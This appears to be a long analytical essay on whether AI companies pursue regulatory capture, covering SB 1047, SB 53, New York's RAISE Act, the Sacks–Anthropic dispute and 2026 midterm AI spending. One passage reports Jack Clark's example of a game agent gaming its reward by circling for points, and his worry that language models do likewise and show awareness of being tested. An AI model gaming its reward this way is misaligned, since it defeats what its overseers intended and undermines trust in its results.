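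When LeCun warned that licences would leave a few companies in control of AI, he worked for a company that hoped to become one of those few by giving its models away. That interest weakens his testimony, just as Altman's interest weakens Altman's. LeCun's argument may still be right. People with no model to give away, including Lazar and colleagues, also fear that a handful of companies could control AI, and Marcus warned the Senate of "technocracy combined with oligarchy" while supporting a licensing agency.

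### The rule that followed

Congress never created the agency Altman proposed. The closest the government came was a set of reporting rules in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued in the same week as the quarrel over open models. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies also had to report acquiring very large computing clusters.

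This was much weaker than a licence. A company had to inform the government, but it did not need permission to train or release a model, and no official could stop a release because a model had failed a test. Every model then on the market was also below the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama of 2024, so even the strongest open-weight model of that year fell outside the rule. California's SB 1047 later used the same threshold.

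If OpenAI was trying to capture regulation in 2023, it got very little. Filing reports under the order costs almost nothing compared with a training run large enough to require them, and the reporting duty could not have kept out a start-up far below the threshold. Ng and LeCun could reply that they had objected in time to prevent something worse. The order did leave the question of open weights undecided, and directed the Department of Commerce to study it.

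One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, answered in July 2024 that the evidence of marginal risk did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. By then the government had neither licensed a frontier model nor forbidden anyone to publish one.

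### What policy experts said about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. They counted an outcome as capture if industry had turned regulation towards private benefit at the public's expense. This definition is broader than Stigler's concern with barriers to entry, because a company can also benefit when the government does nothing.

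The experts mainly worried about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals and neglected others. They mostly expected the large companies to escape strict rules, whereas Ng and LeCun feared that those companies would obtain rules too strict for their competitors. OpenAI's 2022 lobbying in Brussels and Altman's 2025 testimony both fit the experts' view better.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which subjects policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academics, many of whom depend on companies for money or computing power, and nine mentioned its control over the information that officials receive. Seven described officials who deferred to AI companies because of the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media. An executive who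 warns the Senate of catastrophe might use several of these channels at once without asking for any particular law. Agenda-setting is hard to distinguish from honest public warning, since both consist of persuading people that a subject matters.

The study records what 17 people believed, and it can't establish that the companies changed any policy. Its counts show how many experts raised a subject, but a channel that everyone mentions may matter less than one that few outsiders can see. Experts who read the same news and attend the same meetings may also share the same mistakes. To show that capture has happened, someone would have to compare what a company asked for with successive drafts of a law, and then work out what lawmakers would have written without the lobbying. Perrigo could make that comparison for the AI Act because the Commission had to release its documents.

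## California's SB 1047 and who lobbied on each side

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have put safety duties on anyone who trained a very large AI model. If the charge of regulatory capture is right, leading AI companies should have welcomed the bill, since they could easily pay for lawyers and auditors. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it in February. The state Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1, and both houses passed an amended version in late August by about three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many of the companies and investors involved stated their positions in letters, so outsiders can compare their requests with the bill's contents.

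### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027 these were models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The operations threshold was the same as in Biden's executive order, and in June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put it at roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the legislature could change the dollar amount, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

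A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model's weights by training it on more data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the legal developer of the result, with a developer's duties, only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and they cost more than $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if that risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who went to the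 authorities.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The legislature excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, a simple form of the marginal-risk test.

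The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that meant up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, in addition to any damages. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol and how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models.

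The bill required safety assessments before release and independent audits, both of which Altman had recommended. It was milder than the licensing system he had also proposed to the US Senate in 2023, because it let developers release models without the state's permission.

### Would it have covered a start-up?

Two invented companies show how the thresholds worked. Suppose that 10^24 operations cost $1 million, so that 10^26 cost exactly $100 million.

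The first company trains its own small model with 2 × 10^24 operations, for $2 million. Both figures are a fiftieth of the bill's thresholds, so the bill gives the company no duties as a developer. If its training runs grew 4.1-fold every year, the industry trend at the time, they would pass 10^26 operations in just under three years. But if computing power cost half as much by then, the run would cost about $50 million, below the $100 million threshold, and the company would still be exempt. The dollar threshold would therefore have protected small companies better as computing became cheaper.

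The second company downloads a large open-weight model that the bill covers and fine-tunes it to answer legal questions, which takes 2 × 10^23 operations and costs $200,000. To become a developer under the bill, it would have to use 150 times as much computing power and spend $30 million. In 2024 it could not have found a covered model to download, because even Meta's largest Llama fell below the compute threshold.

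Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would still apply to start-ups. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several start-ups it had funded had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run. The firm also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, although the bill's definition of a developer required far more computing power than most modifications use. It counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, but it used the computing power of their original training, and none of them was a fine-tuned version of a covered model.

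Some of its other objections to the draft were sound. The draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, required executives to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and seemed to require a shutdown switch even for copies outside the developer's control. The legislature changed all three before the final vote. Under the final bill, a start-up would have had a developer's duties only if it spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's.

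### Who opposed it and who supported it

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical and biological weapons are a national security matter, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It mentioned its voluntary safety commitments to the White House and three bills in Congress that it supported. OpenAI said those bills would back the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to computing for research, and strengthen the AI workforce, none of which would require OpenAI to do anything.

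Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to enforcement by the state's attorney general and a new state board, but said almost nothing against the tests, protocols or audits. KQED's *How California lawmakers’ AI bills could set a new code of conduct* reported that OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring.

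Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters expressing concern, ThePrint reported. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models by making them liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist".

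Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum also covered dozens of other policies, so it is a poor measure of how much they cared about SB 1047.

Anthropic's position changed as the bill did. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if the legislature made all the changes it listed. It wanted to remove a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill and to stop the state from suing over the content of a safety protocol before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, each company would write and publish its own protocol, and would share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew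 the best ways to prevent a catastrophe, so detailed rules might force companies to adopt the wrong ones. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

The legislature cut the division from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what his company had proposed. Anthropic (2024) thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". The bill still required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. It also still required data centres to check the identity of large customers, a requirement Anthropic wanted to remove. Amodei said companies like his could manage the burden and that the bill would largely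 exempt smaller ones.

Elon Musk supported SB 1047 on X, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). His company xAI also supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account from the supporters' side. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was an adviser to xAI.

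Investors in small companies firmly opposed the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote that it could "undermine competition", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Y Combinator worried about vague wording and about companies being held liable when other people misused their models.

Prominent researchers disagreed about the bill. Fortune (2024) lists Hinton and Bengio among its supporters, and Ng, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and entrepreneur, among its critics. LeCun worked for Meta and Ng invested in start-ups, while Hinton had left Google and Bengio worked at a university. Their positions give little support to the capture charge. If that charge were right, independent experts would be expected to find the rules stricter than the danger required.

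Some people who had worked in AI laboratories wanted stronger oversight. In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They asked companies to be more open and did not address SB 1047, but the Assembly committee began its analysis of the bill with their letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, did support the bill, partly because it would protect whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

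### How the bill could have hurt companies it exempted

The opponents' argument about free models was better than the claim that start-ups would need auditors. Many small companies build on models that larger ones give away. If the bill made giving a model away too risky, those small companies would lose the models they depended on, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned another developer's model took over responsibility for it only when the fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as the smallest covered model had taken to train. The original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety through all changes below that level, and in its analysis the committee doubted that this was possible. By OpenAI's own account, fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, was enough to begin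 changing a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, which the committee thought were roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many.

The final text was less clear about fine-tuned copies. Read literally, it counted a copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake. But a developer still had to test whether later modifications, including those made by strangers with access to the weights, could make its model dangerous.

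The bill also voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to users in exchange for access to its model. This protected the start-up with the legal chatbot, but it gave Meta a reason not to offer the model, because a company that gives its weights away has no revenue from selling access to offset the legal risk.

CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing in part that the liability it created would stop companies from releasing large models openly. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had founded, predicted that start-ups would lose access to advanced models and rely more on proprietary ones. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported responsible development but said the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently said they would not offer some AI models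 in the European Union because of its regulations.

How much harm this would have done depends on what future open models could do. The bill did not affect any open model that start-ups were using in 2024. A developer could still have released a later model if careful testing found no serious danger. If the tests showed that cheap fine-tuning would make the model give practical help with killing thousands of people, the public would have good reason to want it withheld, regardless of the loss to start-ups. The hard cases are those where tests are inconclusive and a cautious lawyer advises against release. Anthropic and Meta agreed that standards for such tests did not exist yet, so there might have been many of these cases.

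The veto did not secure open access to Meta's best models either, since the company later kept the weights of Muse Spark private.

### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This was almost the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that it covered too many companies. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or even more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

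Newsom's objection that the bill ignored small models has some force. Biden's executive order set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had no such provision. The state agency could have lowered the bill's compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum would still have exempted a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train. That minimum also protected start-ups, though. Covering small models would have been harder on small companies, unless the bill used some other test to identify the dangerous models.

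He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This objection is sensible for a law on hiring software, where the harm comes from a particular use, but weaker for the dangers SB 1047 addressed. The same general-purpose model may help one customer with homework and another with a cyberattack, and its developer can't know in advance which customers it will have.

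Newsom's third reason was that regulation should be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and should keep pace with the technology. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, which went against OpenAI's main argument.

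Newsom's veto message does not show how much the lobbying influenced him. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill, and he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. After the veto, he asked several academics, including Li, to analyse the risks of frontier models, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

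### What the lobbying implies about capture

The opposition letters from Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator are weak evidence about whether the bill would have protected the leading companies. Meta gave its models away, and the other two invested in small firms. If the bill favoured the sellers of closed models, as critics alleging capture claimed, all three would have had reason to oppose it.

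OpenAI and Google are more informative cases because they opposed the bill despite having commercial reasons to support it. Both mainly sold access to closed models, so they might have gained customers if Meta had stopped publishing weights. They could also afford an annual audit, a cost that weighs less on large companies. The federal bills OpenAI cited in its letter contained no barrier to competitors, and by 2025 Altman was calling a requirement for government approval "disastrous". This is evidence against the possible reply that OpenAI was holding out for a better barrier from Congress, such as the licences Altman had proposed.

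A narrower account, that companies favour voluntary rules or rules they write themselves, fits better. OpenAI praised its voluntary commitments while opposing a state law that would have enforced similar ones. Wiener answered that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Anthropic wanted the law to require each company to publish a safety protocol but let the company decide its content. Anthropic already had a protocol, so this duty would have added little to its work, while some competitors had none. The bill would also have let courts compare a newcomer's protocol with those of established companies, which would have given those companies some influence over what counted as reasonable care.

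This account explains why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the successor bill, in 2025, since Wiener's office said that bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. It doesn't explain as well Amodei's letter of August 2024, in which he accepted, on balance, a bill that kept several provisions his company had tried to remove. Anthropic had also asked for a minimum cost in the fine-tuning rule, which it said would limit the bill's requirements to larger companies with more resources. A company that wants to write its own rules may also sincerely believe that it understands the technology better than a new state agency would.

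The result supports the sales-pitch charge more than the capture charge, at least for OpenAI and Google. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, and a year later their companies fought a bill meant to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters. The Nation (2024) called this "a real mask-off moment for the AI industry". OpenAI argued that such dangers are a federal responsibility, which is a reasonable position in principle. But Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and that he doubted Congress would act in time. A company that shared both views would have had good reason to accept a state law until a federal one replaced it.

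## The White House's accusation against Anthropic and the fight over state laws

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Ng and LeCun had made a similar accusation in 2023 about rules that nobody had written yet, but Sacks made his two weeks after California enacted SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Readers can therefore check his claim about start-ups against an existing law.

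Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is the text of a talk Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark said, the light reveals "true creatures", and some people are spending a great deal of money to convince everyone that the creatures are clothes.

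Clark's main example was a boat-racing video game. In 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they described a program rewarded for scoring points. It never finished the race, because it earned more points by driving in circles through the same high-scoring targets, hitting walls and catching fire. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, since their trainers can reward only a rough measure of helpfulness. He added that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more often acted as though it knew it was an AI system, and that such systems were starting to write parts of the software used to build their successors.

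The essay partly supports the charge that such warnings are a sales pitch. Clark praised Sonnet 4.5 as excellent at coding just before he described it as a pile of clothes beginning to move, and he predicted that AI would go further than almost anyone expected. His word "creatures" is also the kind of language the DAIR authors had objected to in 2023. But he asked for very little regulation. He wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, on users' mental health and on systems that misbehave. He did not propose licences or any limit on who may build AI.

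### The answers to Sacks

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed a state law only because Congress was slow. He compared the disclosures in SB 53 to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry.

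A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but a weaker one for those that train their own models, because they are potential competitors and a law could burden them without Anthropic losing any customers.

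Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Greylock had invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk, a competitor of Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". His complaint was about one state's power, so it could be right even if the law in question were harmless to start-ups.

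### What California asks of a start-up

SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, the same figure as in Biden's executive order and SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) then divides these developers by size. A "large frontier developer" had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must:

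- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control.

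A company that sells a legal chatbot built on Claude, or on an open-weight model it fine-tunes with little compute, has no duties under SB 53, because it has not itself used anything close to the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that does train a model above the threshold must publish a short report with its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Most companies put this information on a product page anyway. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish employees who report dangers.

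Amodei was therefore slightly wrong to say that the law exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, because it exempts them only from the demanding duties. The state's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, also applies only to the large developers. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

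Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for such laws is also doubtful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The state Senate had already approved the bill 37 to 0 when Anthropic publicly endorsed it on 8 September, in the last week of the session. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption, so it helped shape the bill before endorsing it. But this counts against the capture charge, since a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have opposed the exemption.

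Some of the bill's opponents complained that it was too lenient on small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the legislature that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They gave the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model, and cited the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. This is a reasonable criticism of the law as a safety measure, but it contradicts Sacks. The law can hardly have been designed to burden small developers if large technology companies' lobbyists wanted it to cover more of them.

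Andreessen Horowitz objected to state AI laws on other grounds. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that two of the firm's executives argued that many such bills might violate the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits a state's power to interfere with trade across its borders. OpenAI said it could "live with" SB 53, but only after the bill had passed, The Decoder reports.

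### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would make her changes the next year, and they did.

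The changes brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the first version defined a large developer by computing power, while the final one uses the $500 million revenue threshold. The first version would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

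| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Trained with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None |
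| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | From 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are outside the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the start-up with the legal chatbot would have no duties in New York either. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note an important difference from California: New York's Department of Financial Services gets a new office that can make further rules. Large frontier developers must pay towards the cost of oversight, and academic research is exempt, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations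 (RAISE Act)*. A future rule from that office could still hurt smaller developers, but the act itself puts most of the cost on companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What speaks for the charge

Sacks was wrong about start-ups, but there is better evidence that Anthropic got the kind of law it wanted. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to let each company write its own safety protocol and to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents. SB 53 does both. Legislators also made the bill milder before passing it. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

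Anthropic (2025) wrote in its endorsement that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It hoped for a "level playing field" on which no company could gain by disclosing less. The law would therefore require little extra work from Anthropic and more from competitors that had published less. But the full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so Anthropic's advantage is over large companies such as Meta or xAI, and start-ups gain from it too.

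Anthropic also suggested additions to the law, including more detail about companies' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. It did not ask the legislature to restore the audits or the higher penalties. This is some evidence of self-interest, because an audit would have checked Anthropic's claims, while more detailed disclosure would mostly have required it to publish more of what it already wrote. Anthropic may also have wanted to get the bill past a governor who had vetoed the last one.

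In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic said it liked the distinction between large and small companies partly because it did not want to be "accused of stifling competition". An exemption proposed for appearances protects start-ups as well as any other, but a company that cares mainly about appearances might abandon it once people stop watching.

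Auditing strengthens the charge. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a system for auditing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed them. Audits are a fixed cost that the largest companies can bear most easily. Auditors are also paid for this work, which gives them a reason to want more of it.

How much a large developer gains depends on what passing an audit is worth. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI systems. A developer sued for injury or damage could have used the certificate in its defence. That defence is worth most to a company with many users and a lot of money to lose in court. Certificates can also matter where the law does not require them. If a hospital's lawyers prefer certified suppliers, a start-up may have to buy an audit it can barely afford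 or lose the sale.

However, people with no commercial stake have also asked for independent checks. Newsom's expert group emphasised independent evaluation, and the legislative committee noted that SB 53 had lost its audit requirement despite that advice. Without audits, the public has to trust each company's account of its own safety, which hardly protects better against capture. An auditing system would favour incumbents if small developers had to pay the same price as large ones, or if the large companies chose the auditors and wrote the standards. Basing the fee on revenue and having auditors answer to the state would remove most of that advantage.

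Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture in August 2026, this time saying it would harm open-source models as well as start-ups, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A DMV is an American state office that issues driving licences. A licensing system might well have the effect Sacks described, and Altman's 2023 proposal could have had it too. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require anyone to get a licence.

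### Who should make the rules

When Congress preempts state laws, it can replace them with a national standard, as it has done for some consumer products, or leave the subject unregulated. The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws, in 2025, included no national standard. Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on such laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending bill. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Amodei objected that it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

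After Congress refused to limit state AI laws, the White House tried to do so by executive order in December 2025. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the order relies on lawsuits by the Department of Justice and cuts in federal broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. But a state that depends on broadband money may decide not to pass an AI law.

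In 2026 the administration went back to Congress to push for a single federal framework for AI, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. After the November elections, the industry's political groups and their opponents were still fighting over whether such a framework should replace state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

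The best argument for preemption is mostly about state laws on subjects other than frontier models, such as chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software. These laws can apply to companies of any size. A start-up with ten employees and customers in thirty states may have to follow thirty sets of rules without the lawyers Google has to handle them. Sacks has warned that a "patchwork" of this kind would slow American companies in the race with China. His argument is sound for small companies, but it supports uniform rules, and the moratorium would have left many subjects with no rules at all. It would also have stopped states from dealing with the present harms that critics accuse the industry of ignoring.

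Anthropic says it would also prefer a federal standard. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting, and it stops the state's cities from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. Both camps think one national law would be best, but they disagree about what should happen until Congress writes it.

### Money in the midterms

Both camps then spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger network on the industry's side, began in August 2025 and wants a national framework in place of state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which draws on federal election filings, says the network had $125 million from donors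 including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which draws partly on The Intercept's analysis of the filings, reports that Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The $125 million is the network's own figure for all its parts, while the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The network has one committee for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can pay for political issue advertisements without naming its donors.

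On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Scripps News reports that it raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. About $40 million is a large sum in a congressional election, but it is only about half a percent of the $7 billion in annualized revenue that Amodei reported in October 2025, so the gift is not much of a costly signal. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, so their gift is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than Anthropic's gift is of Anthropic's.

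The most expensive contest between the two was a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost, which was a victory for the industry's network, but the losing side spent almost twice as much, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race.

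Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, did win House seats with Public First's help. Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, UA.News reports.

Overall, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (59%). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher win rate may not mean that its spending changed more results. Backing safe candidates may still benefit a committee, because new members of Congress will remember who helped them.

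Candidates backed by the industry did less well in closer races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that two Republican candidates for the House, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. It also cites a New York Times report that Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September.

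Neither network spent heavily on the general election. The Intercept's analysis, published days before the vote, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national Democratic wave in which several winning candidates campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. The wave would have hurt most Republicans whatever their views on AI, so the results are only weak evidence of how voters judged the safety laws.

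Who funded Leading the Future is more informative about Sacks's charge than which of its candidates won. If the RAISE Act protected companies like OpenAI from small competitors, Brockman would have had little reason to fund a network that set out to end the career of the act's author. His donations make more sense if the large companies also expected state laws to burden them.

### Telling safety from advantage

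Both networks get much of their money from people who profit from AI. NDTV Profit describes them as "unabashed promoters of AI", though they disagree over regulation. Anthropic may win customers, employees and the goodwill of future regulators by being known as careful. Andreessen and Brockman stand to lose money if states regulate AI more strictly.

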